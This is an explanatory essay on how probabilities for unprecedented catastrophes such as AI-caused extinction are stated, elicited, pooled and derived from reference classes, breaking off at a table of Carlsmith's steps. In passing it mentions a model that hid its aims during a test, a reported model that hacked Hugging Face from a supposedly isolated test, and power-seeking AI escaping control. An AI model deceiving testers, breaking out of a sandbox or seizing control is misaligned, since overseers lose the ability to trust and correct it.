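# Probability estimates, agreed tests and scenarios for judging unprecedented catastrophic risk

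## What does a probability mean for a catastrophe that has never happened?

A global catastrophic risk is a possible event that would seriously harm people across the world, such as a nuclear war between great powers, an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes human control. Researchers usually distinguish two degrees of severity. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on the dangers of AI, calls a risk catastrophic when it would affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but leave recovery possible. It calls a risk existential when humanity could never regain its full potential, because everyone has died or the survivors have permanently lost control of their future.

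Some of these catastrophes have never happened, so there are no past cases from which to calculate their frequency. Governments and researchers who want to know how likely they are mostly ask knowledgeable people for a number. The answer is usually a point estimate, which in this case is a single probability that a particular catastrophe will happen by a particular date. For AI, this number is nicknamed p(doom), and published values range from close to zero to above 99%.

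In September 2026, one such estimate set off a public row. Jacob Coxon, who had worked as a researcher at two leading AI companies, OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to act on the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

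Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI backed the warning, while a senior Pentagon official dismissed it as a "doom loop" (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*). Many commentators took Hubinger's post for a communications blunder or for fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing (Axios, 2026, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*). Others criticized the number itself. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called it "a hunch with a percent sign", and Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, pointed out that nobody has a formula for the odds of an AI apocalypse. The economist Tim Harford has argued against exchanging such numbers at all. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer whose own estimate of 10% to 20% circulates widely, told CNN that anyone who offers such a figure is "really just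 making a wild guess" (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*).

The critics were right that nobody had measured anything. But a number can have a clear meaning even if it is a bad guess, and nobody can judge Hubinger's 10% without first knowing what it is 10% of.

### What an estimate has to specify

A probability applies to a statement that will turn out to be true or false, so an estimate has to specify the event, the date by which it would happen, the conditions assumed, and whose judgment it is. Hubinger's post was fairly clear on these points, and clearer than the retellings of it. It gave his own probability that all humans would die because of AI within ten years, with no conditions attached.

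The meaning of an estimate depends on its time period, which some reports changed or left out. Shendruk quoted Hubinger's "within the next decade" accurately but a few lines later described a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030", which cuts ten years to about four. If the danger were spread evenly over the period, 10% in ten years would be about 4% in four, so the restated claim is more than twice as strong as the original. The slip is easy to make because Coxon had written "by the end of the decade" in the same exchange. Axios' opening line merged the two phrases into a warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade". Andrew Doyle gives Hinton's range as 10% to 20% within thirty years, while Axios and Scribner give it with no date. Spread evenly, Hinton's range is 3.5% to 7% per decade, well below Hubinger's figure, but a reader who sees the undated range beside that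 figure would think Hinton was more worried.

Reports of an estimate can add conditions as well as drop them. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reported the risk as 10% "without proper safeguards". Hubinger had set no such condition, and he had written "more than" 10%, which is a lower bound rather than a point estimate. In a follow-up quoted in Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, he said he thought the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that build better AI systems. This is how he thought the catastrophe could happen, and his estimate already allows for the chance that AI never develops this way.

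Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, wrote that *if* people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently. This is a conditional forecast because it assumes that something else happens first. Multiplying a conditional probability by the probability of its condition gives the unconditional probability of both happening. Someone who gives superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving within ten years, and extinction a 25% chance if it does, holds an unconditional probability of 0.4 × 0.25 = 10% (ignoring other routes to extinction through AI). That person could truthfully answer "10%" or "25%" depending on the question, so two people who quote those different numbers may not disagree.

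Speakers in a single broadcast can attribute the same estimate to different people. In PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), the host credited the "roughly 10 percent" to Coxon. The guest, a Wall Street Journal reporter, paraphrased Hubinger as saying "We think", which made one man's opinion sound something like a company finding.

The largest confusion is over which event a probability refers to, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the best example. Lists of p(doom) values commonly put him at 10% to 25%. In 2023 he gave that range for the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Blaze Media's *Google invests $2 billion in AI company* includes those words under a headline about a one in four chance of destroying humanity. When an interviewer asked for his p(doom) in September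 2025, Amodei said he hated the term and gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) explained the term as the probability that AI destroys humanity.

He did not mention extinction on either occasion, and he gave no date. He assigned the remaining 75% to things going "really, really well", which leaves no room for a middling future, so the bad 25% presumably covers much more than extinction. Later accounts described the figure differently. The headline of Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* attached it to job losses and security risks. Wright and Shendruk both defined p(doom) as the chance that AI wipes out humankind, then listed Amodei's range under it. An AI-written summary in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *Anthropic CEO Warns of Existential AI Risks and Imminent Superhuman Capabilities* (2026), added a condition missing from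 both of his statements, that the harm would follow if AI is "not properly regulated".

Hubinger's own estimates are also hard to compare. Wright notes that Hubinger once put his "chance of existential risk from AI" at around 80%, while his new figure is "more than 10%". The gap may reflect different questions rather than a change of mind or arbitrary numbers. An existential catastrophe includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, and the older figure had no ten-year limit. Fortune (2026) also compared unlike figures when it called his new estimate close to the 10% from a 2022 survey of AI researchers, which had counted outcomes short of extinction too.

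### Frequencies and degrees of belief

Even when the statement is fixed, its probability can mean one of two things. One is a frequency, which is how often something happened among similar cases. If thieves took 30 of the 1,000 bicycles left at a railway station last year, the frequency of theft was 3%. For someone wondering about the next bicycle, that 3% is the base rate, and the 1,000 bicycles are the reference class, the past cases they consider comparable.

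Choosing the class takes judgment even here. Suppose that 200 of the bicycles had cable locks and that thieves took 20 of those. The risk of theft is then 10% for an owner with a cable lock and 1.25% (10 in 800) for an owner with a heavier lock. We can't determine from the station's records alone which class to use for a cable-locked bicycle parked under a camera.

A subjective probability is a person's degree of belief that an event will happen, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a football fan gives the home side a 20% chance of winning tonight, that means roughly that he would think $20 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if they win. *What is "p(doom)"?* compares predictions about AI to predictions about a sports game. Someone with a p(doom) of 20% is stating a degree of belief rather than a frequency in past cases, and need not have a formal model behind the figure. Bets can't give meaning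 to a probability of extinction, since nobody would be left to collect, but a comparison with a known chance can. Hubinger's "more than 10%" means that he thinks the death of all humans within ten years is more likely than drawing the one black ball at random from a bag of ten.

Much of the September argument came from people mistaking a degree of belief for a frequency. Axios wrote that a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. People outside heard something closer to the failure rate of an aircraft. Shendruk draws the same contrast in complaining that the odds of dying in a plane crash come from a century of safety data, while nothing like that exists for AI. That is true, so the 10% can't be read as a frequency, but it doesn't settle how much weight one person's belief deserves.

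Ordinary forecasts can be checked for calibration, which is agreement between the probabilities someone states and how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if rain falls on about 30 of every 100 days for which she announced a 30% chance of it. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* uses the example of superforecasters, people with top records on short-range and mostly geopolitical questions. When one of them gives a ceasefire a 17% chance, the number is useful because the same person has given 17% to hundreds of other events and about 17% of them happened. Calibration describes a forecaster's estimates over many questions, so a single estimate can't be well or badly calibrated.

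A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it stays dry. She gets her best expected score by announcing the probability she believes. If she believes 70%, announcing 70% gives her an expected score of 0.21, while announcing 90% to sound more certain gives her 0.25.

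The logarithmic score takes the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. The choice between this and the Brier score matters a great deal for rare events. Suppose one person gave a disaster a 1% probability, another gave it 0.1%, and it happened. Their Brier scores would be almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic penalties would be 4.6 and 6.9.

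### Changing a probability when evidence arrives

Degrees of belief are supposed to move with the evidence, and Bayes's rule gives the size of the move. It is simplest in odds, the chance that something is true against the chance that it is not, so that 10% becomes 1 to 9:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose someone puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10%, and then a lab reports that its newest model hid its aims during a test. She judges such a report three times as probable if the world is heading for catastrophe as if it is not. Multiplying her prior odds of 1:9 by 3 gives posterior odds of 3:9, or 1:3, which is a probability of 25%.

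The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but the prior and the ratio can be disputed. Both are judgments here, whereas with bicycles they could come from counts. People can also agree about the evidence and still disagree about the risk. A second person who accepts the same ratio of three but started at 0.1% ends at about 0.3%, so after the same report, one person's probability for the catastrophe is still more than eighty times the other's.

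### How unprecedented is unprecedented?

An event is unprecedented when its reference class contains no case of it. This is a matter of degree, because people can draw the class more widely or more narrowly. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would have close precedents. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe, and Grey and Segerie put the toll of the 1918 influenza at 50 to 100 million. A global nuclear war has never happened, but two atomic bombings have, as have crises that stopped short of war. Human extinction through AI has even less precedent, with no smaller version on record. Still, some of the steps people imagine leading to it have happened on a small scale. Maxwell mentions OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that one of its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test that was meant to be isolated.

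The absence of a catastrophe so far is also weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. Between 1945 and 2026 the world went 81 years without a nuclear war. If the chance of one had been 0.1% every year, the chance of going that long without one would have been about 92%. If it had been 1% every year, the chance would still have been about 44%. The record is only about twice as likely under the lower risk as under the higher one, so it should barely change the mind of anyone who already had a firm view.

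In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for a policy research center at Georgetown University, Lohn (2026) accepts that subjective expert judgment may be the best evidence available on AI catastrophe, but argues that policymakers need not ask for it as a probability. There are broadly three ways to proceed. People can give point estimates, stating the probability of a defined event by a defined date, and others can compare or combine the answers. Parties who disagree can agree on a test, specifying an observation beforehand and what each possible result would imply. Analysts can also use scenarios, describing an internally consistent course of events, with or without a probability, and examining what would follow from it.

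## How are these probabilities elicited, and how much does the method change them?

Group estimates of catastrophic risk mostly come from three procedures. In a one-off survey, people answer once and alone. On a Delphi panel, they answer anonymously, read what the others wrote, and may revise their answers over several rounds. In a forecasting tournament, they also argue with one another and compete for money. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods*, a review of attempts to quantify existential hazards, called for more structured ways of asking experts, but structured methods have not produced agreement. When researchers ask how likely AI is to cause extinction or something close to it, the median answer ranges from 1 in 30 million to about 50%. Much of that range comes from how they ask the question and whom they ask.

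### One-off surveys

The simplest procedure is to send many people the same questions. For the 2023 round of its Expert Survey on Progress in AI, the research group AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues and offered to pay them for taking part, according to its *FAQ*. The invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views on extinction would have no special reason to respond. About 15% of those contacted, 2,778 people, took part.

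AI Impacts asked everyone for the probability that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, with human extinction as the example. It also asked everyone a second question, in one of three wordings chosen at random. Some people gave the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Others gave the probability that this would happen within 100 years. The rest gave the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause such an outcome. The median was 10% for the wording about control, and 5% for the first question and for each of the other two wordings.

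These answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction (someone might also use it to build a weapon), so the outcome in the control wording can't be more likely than the one in the general wording. Different people saw each wording, so no individual was inconsistent, but random groups of this size should have held similar views. Mentioning a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. The 100-year limit did not change the median, though it should have lowered the answers at least a little.

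AI Impacts takes the similarity of the four medians as a sign that the result is robust. That is partly justified, since no wording brought the median anywhere near 0.1%. But changing a phrase can double the answer, so we can't use the survey to determine whether AI researchers believe the probability is 5% or 10%. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024, and in October 2025 it still listed the results as "coming soon".

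### The Delphi panel

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports an MIT Delphi study of 272 AI experts in 37 countries. In September 2025, each expert chose the risks they knew something about from a list of 24. For each chosen risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was within five years. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and companies would take "pragmatic" measures against the risk.

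In October the researchers showed the experts histograms of the panel's answers, along with the anonymous reasons people had written. Everyone could then change their numbers, and in November they repeated the process. Anonymity is meant to stop people from deferring to the most senior experts, and the written reasons help expose misunderstandings. In total, 214 experts finished all three rounds. The survey software filled in each person's earlier answers, which saved them work but also made it easiest to leave those answers unchanged.

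Under business as usual, the panel's average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest for AI systems with dangerous capabilities (21.5%) and for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%). With pragmatic measures, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

Saeri and colleagues warn against concluding from 18 separate chances of 10% that some catastrophe is nearly certain. They never asked for the probability of at least one catastrophe, and the risks overlap. For example, an AI that helped someone make a bioweapon would count under both of the top two risks. They also describe the figures as summaries of belief, and note that small changes in the definitions of harm could move some risks across the 10% line.

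### The tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, added debate between participants and financial incentives. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the organizers recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general, to bring together two groups with different grounds for claiming to know about the future.

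The tournament had four stages. First, everyone forecast alone. The organizers then put superforecasters and experts into separate online teams to compare forecasts and reasons. In the third stage, the organizers merged teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. In the last stage, teams read another team's written case. There were 59 questions, and participants typically spent dozens of hours on them, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). The paper treats the results as the best available estimates of the danger from engineered pandemics.

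Paying people for accuracy was difficult because nobody can grade a forecast about 2100 for many decades. For the long-range questions, the organizers also asked participants to predict each other's answers and rewarded those who came close, a method called reciprocal scoring. The idea is that if everyone else is trying hard to find the truth, the best guess at their answer should be near the truth. Bonuses went to people who both predicted the others well and wrote persuasive explanations.

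Suppose an expert taking part in reciprocal scoring believes that the chance of extinction is 20% but expects the other participants to settle on 1%. She scores highest by predicting 1% for them, whether or not her own estimate is right. The method therefore rewards her for knowing the group's opinion, but not for noticing something the group has missed.

Competition can distort forecasts even when they can be scored against actual outcomes. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) discusses an earlier tournament, funded by a US intelligence agency, that had public leaderboards of the best forecasters. It points out that competing for rank may remove the incentive for honesty that a good scoring rule provides. Someone who wants to finish first may do better with a bold guess than with an honest one.

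Predictions of other people's opinions are also easy to misreport. For LEAP, a later expert panel, the Institute asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" course. The average answer was 23%, which the Institute's report at first gave as the probability of rapid progress. The Institute corrected this after readers objected, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*.

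The tournament's median forecasts for 2100 were as follows. A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Human extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

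Measuring in percentage points, the Institute reported that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. Percentage points make any disagreement about small probabilities look small. As ratios, the two disagreements about extinction are nearly equal, with the experts' median about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war.

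The medians also don't show how much people disagreed within each group. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%, a factor of 48, so two AI experts chosen at random could easily differ by more than the two groups' medians did. People who gave high numbers for AI also tended to give high numbers for pandemics and nuclear weapons, which suggests that part of each answer reflected a general outlook rather than knowledge of a particular danger.

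Few participants changed their minds after this discussion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as Bayes's rule requires, but less puzzling if they were looking for support for what they already believed, in a debate where no result was likely to embarrass them soon. The paper's evidence for the second explanation is that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

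Participants had more ordinary explanations. Commenting under the Institute's announcement, one doubted that comment threads were suited to such complicated subjects. Another recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the question by the time they came. A third remembered a teammate who gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050. Four months of mostly written argument, spread over 59 questions, didn't resolve these disputes, but given these problems, that is weaker evidence than it seems that argument can't resolve them.

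Those who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates for every risk. Among superforecasters, the top fifth by this measure put AI extinction at 0.088%, against 0.38% for all superforecasters. People tend to assume that others think as they do, and in a group where most people gave low numbers, that assumption would have helped those who gave low numbers themselves. The result therefore may not show that the most perceptive forecasters were the least worried. Accuracy on real events would be a better guide, and the two groups did about equally well overall on the 38 short-range questions settled so far, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

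### What counts as a catastrophe

The MIT panel gave several risks a chance of more than 10% within five years, while the tournament's superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01%. Readers who compare these estimates may think one group is badly wrong.

The two studies asked about different events. The tournament's definition requires about 800 million deaths. The MIT panel's requires more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a comparable harm that has no price, such as the collapse of democratic norms or privacy (the examples in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*). The financial threshold is easier to meet than the death threshold, since Hurricane Katrina alone caused more than $100 billion in damage. The guide the MIT experts used also counted power failures across several countries and a general inability to tell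 what is true.

Saeri and colleagues report that estimates for the stricter event in earlier tournaments ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Their own estimate for dangerous capabilities, 21.5%, is roughly 60 to 2,000 times as high. The best way to find out how much of the gap comes from the definition is to ask the same people about both kinds of event. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* did this in mid-2026. Its median expert gave 62% by 2050 for an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion, but 1% (with slow AI progress) or 5% (with rapid progress) for one that kills a tenth of humanity.

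Changing the definition changed those experts' estimates by a factor of 12 to 62, and it probably matters more over shorter periods. In the tournament, superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe was about six times as likely as extinction from AI by 2100, but 100 times as likely by 2030. The definition could therefore explain most of the gap between the MIT study and the tournament. Saeri and colleagues found that their results agreed to within a factor of ten with those from forecasting platforms, where one question used a threshold of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion.

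Some of the remaining factor of ten may come from how the MIT experts had to answer. The panel gave every risk, including users' exposure to toxic content, a more than 5% chance of catastrophe even with pragmatic measures in place. People who have to divide 100 points among five boxes tend to put some in each. If they answer in whole points, they also can't give a probability between 0 and 1%, such as one in ten thousand.

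### Percentages and "1 in X"

The largest known effect of a response scale comes from a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament. The organizers asked 912 college graduates to give the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. The median answer was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up, the organizers asked people from the same sample the question in a different form. They first showed respondents ten known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then completed the phrase "1 in X". The median was now 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The estimate for AI had been 2%, or 1 in 50, so it fell by a factor of 600,000.

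The organizers had changed both the scale and the examples, either of which could plausibly have affected the answers, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. People mostly meet percentages in cases such as elections and rain, where the numbers run from about 5 to 95, so someone who thinks a disaster extremely unlikely may write 1% or 2%. But 2% is 1 in 50, which does not sound extremely unlikely, especially next to the lightning example. The follow-up has its own bias, because a list that goes down to 1 in 10 million encourages tiny answers. Neither 2% nor 1 in 30 million should be treated as what the public really believes, since most of these people probably had no number in mind until someone asked for one.

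The public's percentage estimates aren't stable either. Rethink Priorities (2024) reports an earlier US survey in which the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was around 15%, while the most common answer was about 1%. That median is more than seven times the college graduates' median.

A member of the Institute's staff, speaking personally, expected the change of format to have a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already held considered views and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. That seems reasonable, but an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would still change the experts' answers by a factor of 600. The experts also had anchors. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%, and the AI experts' median was 3%.

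### Five people, three averages

After people give their estimates, someone has to combine them. Suppose five people put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 5%, 10% and 60%. The mean is about 15%, while the median, the middle estimate, is 5%.

A third method is the geometric mean of odds. It turns each probability into odds, multiplies the five odds together and takes the fifth root:

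(1/9,999 × 1/999 × 1/19 × 1/9 × 3/2)^(1/5) ≈ 0.0154

Odds of 0.0154 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 1.5%. The same five people have now produced 15%, 5% and 1.5%.

The three methods also react differently when one person becomes more extreme:

| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 15% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Most worried person says 99% instead of 60% | 23% | 5% | 3.4% |
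| Least worried person says 0.0001% instead of 0.01% | 15% | 5% | 0.6% |

The mean depends mostly on the highest answers and barely changes if a skeptic says one in a million instead of one in ten thousand. It is the right choice for someone who thinks that one of the five is correct and has no idea which. The median doesn't depend on how far the highest and lowest answers are from the rest, which limits the effect of careless answers but also leaves out information that a well-informed outlier might have.

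The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to both very low and very high estimates, and it is consistent with Bayes's rule. If all five people learn something that triples their odds, the combined odds triple too, so the group gets the same result whether it updates before or after pooling. But a single answer of exactly zero makes the combined estimate zero, however high the other four are, and some superforecasters in the tournament gave that answer.

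Published studies rarely report all three. For AI Impacts' general wording, the 2023 median was 5% but the mean was 16.2%, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes, so a journalist could quote either as "what AI researchers think". The MIT study reports means and the tournament reports medians, which widens the gap between their estimates. If the MIT experts' answers were as skewed as those in the AI Impacts survey, their median for dangerous capabilities would be about 7%, compared with the reported mean of 21.5%.

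### Who answers

Critics of the AI Impacts survey have often suggested that worried people were more likely to reply. AI Impacts has a good answer to the crude version of this criticism. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so a bloc of committed activists can't have produced the result. Few people quit when they reached the questions about extinction. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and AI Impacts calculated that the median would still have been 5% even if all the dropouts had been the least worried people in the sample.

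The 85% who never took part are harder to account for. If 40% of those who replied gave an answer below 5%, the median for everyone AI Impacts contacted would fall below 5% as long as 52% of the others would have done the same. The nonrespondents would therefore need to be only slightly more skeptical than the respondents. The differences AI Impacts could check could bias the results in either direction. Women replied less often than men and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also replied less often, but gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment.

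The MIT panel was more open to self-selection. Of the 826 experts whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 (20%) took part. The other 109 panelists came through professional networks or a public form on which people could nominate themselves. Experts rated only the risks in their own areas, so as few as 34 people rated a given risk. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for the survey may be more concerned than other experts, and that specialists may be especially concerned about risks in their own specialty.

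In the tournament, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement has long treated extinction through AI as a priority, so the experts' median partly reflects the views of one community. A commenter on the Institute's announcement also pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually willing to take strange-sounding arguments seriously.

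Other groups give much higher numbers. At a public event at Harvard about the dangers of AI, the audience's average probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5% before the event, on a question adapted from AI Impacts' general wording. The audience had chosen to attend, but self-selection may not explain the whole difference, because they also ticked ranges instead of writing a number and answered more than two years after AI Impacts' respondents. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, three-quarters of respondents gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, compared with only about 40% of AI Impacts' respondents, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025).

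Choosing the panel more carefully would not remove the problem, because people disagree about who the experts are. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many people highly skilled in machine learning had little exposure to basic AI safety ideas. A safety researcher could say that these people give low estimates because they haven't studied the question, and a skeptic could reply that people mostly study it full-time because they already believe the danger is real. Both are probably right about some of the people they have in mind, and a survey organizer has to decide which group to invite.

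## Why do different starting frameworks give different answers?

People's estimates also differ because of decisions they make, often without noticing, before they reach a number. They choose which past cases to compare the catastrophe with, whether to divide it into steps, how to handle any steps they are unsure about, and how far to trust the whole calculation. Any of these decisions can change the answer by a factor of ten or more, even with the same evidence.

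### Which past cases count

The record of stolen bicycles at the station gave a risk of 3%, 10% or 1.25%, depending on which bicycles counted as similar. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), Alan Hájek argued that it affects every account of probability that is any use for making decisions. Others usually see it as a problem only for people who define probability as a frequency, because a degree of belief concerns a single event and doesn't seem to need a class.

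Suppose probabilities are degrees of belief, and the only rule is that a person's beliefs must be consistent with one another. Then a p(doom) of 0.001% and one of 90% are equally acceptable, and neither gives anyone else a reason to act. The argument is roughly that a belief can guide action only if facts about the world constrain it. The natural constraint is how often similar events have happened, but the believer then has to decide which events count as similar. Devanesan (2023), in *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case*, applies this to medicine, where the hard part of judging one patient's chances is deciding which objective facts should constrain the doctor's belief.

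Hájek's own answer is that all probabilities are conditional. A bicycle has one probability of theft given its lock and another given its lock and the camera, but none that is independent of such conditions. He concedes that this doesn't solve the practical problem, because the owner still has to choose which probability to act on.

For AI, the choice of class can settle the answer almost by itself. A standard tool for turning a short record into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession. If an event happened in *s* out of *n* past cases, the rule gives the next case a probability of

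(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Suppose we class advanced AI with major inventions and count 100 of them, none of which ended humanity. Laplace's rule of succession then gives a 1/102 chance, or about 1%, that AI will. If we instead class AI with the arrival of a more intelligent species, the estimate is much higher. When *Homo sapiens* spread across the world, at least four other human species were alive, including the Neanderthals. All four are gone, so the same rule gives 5/6, or 83%. Both comparisons have obvious faults. Most inventions don't make plans of their own, and the other human species may have died out partly because of the climate or merged with ours by interbreeding. The estimates differ only because of the comparison chosen, since neither uses any other fact about AI.

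### Records with no disasters in them

When the event has never happened, *s* is zero and the rule reduces to 1/(n + 2). After 81 years without a nuclear war, it gives a probability of 1/83, or about 1.2%, for the next year. *Homo sapiens* has survived for roughly 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries, so the rule gives a probability of 1/3,002, or about 0.03%, for extinction in the next century.

These estimates depend heavily on when the record starts. Someone could argue that the relevant history of human extinction began in 1945, when people first built weapons that might destroy civilization. That leaves 81 years of survival instead of 300,000. After *n* years of survival, the rule gives a probability of *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1) that the event happens at least once in the next *m* years, so the chance of extinction within a century is 100/182, or 55%. This is about 1,600 times the chance given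 by the 300,000-year record, although both calculations are based on humanity's survival so far.

Narrowing the reference class to more relevant years can also raise the estimate, even if no catastrophe happened in those years. If the Cold War was a different era, we might count only the 35 years since it ended. The estimated annual probability of nuclear war then rises from 1.2% to 1/37, or 2.7%, because a shorter record without a nuclear war is weaker evidence that the risk is low.

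The other hidden choice is the prior, which is the assumption about how likely each possible rate is before looking at any evidence. Laplace's rule treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which is equivalent to adding two imaginary years to the record, one with a war and one without. A common alternative, Jeffreys's prior, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100%, and is equivalent to adding half a year of each kind. The annual probability of nuclear war is then 0.5/82, or 0.6%, half of Laplace's figure. Someone who thought nuclear wars were inherently rare might add a hundredth of a year with a war and one year without, and would get 0.01%.

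This choice hardly matters when there is plenty of data. If there had been ten nuclear wars in those 81 years, Laplace's rule would give 13.3% and Jeffreys's prior 12.8%. But there have been none, so the numerator comes entirely from the prior, and doubling it doubles the answer.

One way to base an estimate on real events is to extrapolate from smaller disasters. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* estimates from past wars, plagues and famines that a disaster killing 10% of people happens about once in five centuries. That implies a chance of about 14% between 2022 and 2100, which falls between the superforecasters' 9% and the experts' 20% in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In the same data, disasters ten times as deadly were about a tenth as frequent. If that pattern held up to extinction, a disaster would kill everyone about once in 5,000 years, or some 60 times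 in our species' history so far. The pattern must therefore stop holding somewhere between a bad plague and extinction, but the historical record can't show where.

### Nobody records an extinction

The 300,000 years of survival may also be weaker evidence than they appear. If the risk had been much higher, humanity would probably have died out, but anyone still here to examine the record would see that it was unbroken. Philosophers call this an observer-selection effect.

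The evidence we get from our survival depends greatly on whether we count worlds with no surviving observers. The chance of surviving 3,000 centuries is about 41% if the risk is 0.03% per century, and about 8 in 100 trillion if it is 1%. Taken at face value, our survival therefore favors the lower risk by a likelihood ratio of about five trillion. But if we count only worlds with surviving observers, survival is certain at either risk, so the ratio is 1 and our survival is not evidence for either.

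The usual reply is a thought experiment from the philosopher John Leslie. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all of them miss. The prisoner could never have observed his own death, but he should still conclude from his survival that they far more likely meant to miss than missed by accident. This reasoning is persuasive for someone who existed before the shots and knew they were coming. It is less clear that it applies to a species, since none of us was alive 300,000 years ago, waiting to see whether humanity would survive.

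We can get a rough figure for natural risks without settling this dispute by looking at species whose extinction we would have survived. A typical mammal species lasts around a million years, which implies an extinction risk of about 0.01% per century, close to the figure from our own record. The selection effect is also weaker for nuclear war, which would probably have left many survivors who could study it.

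We can't learn much about AI from either record. For nearly all of those 300,000 years, the things that could have killed everyone were asteroids, volcanoes and disease, and a low natural risk is no evidence that the risk from a new, man-made threat is low.

### Multiplying the steps

When no reference class seems to fit, analysts often break a catastrophe into steps that look easier to judge. The best-known example for AI is Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report he wrote in 2021 for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as scientific research, military strategy and persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what power over people would let them do. He gave each of six steps a probability, assuming all the earlier steps had happened.

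| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
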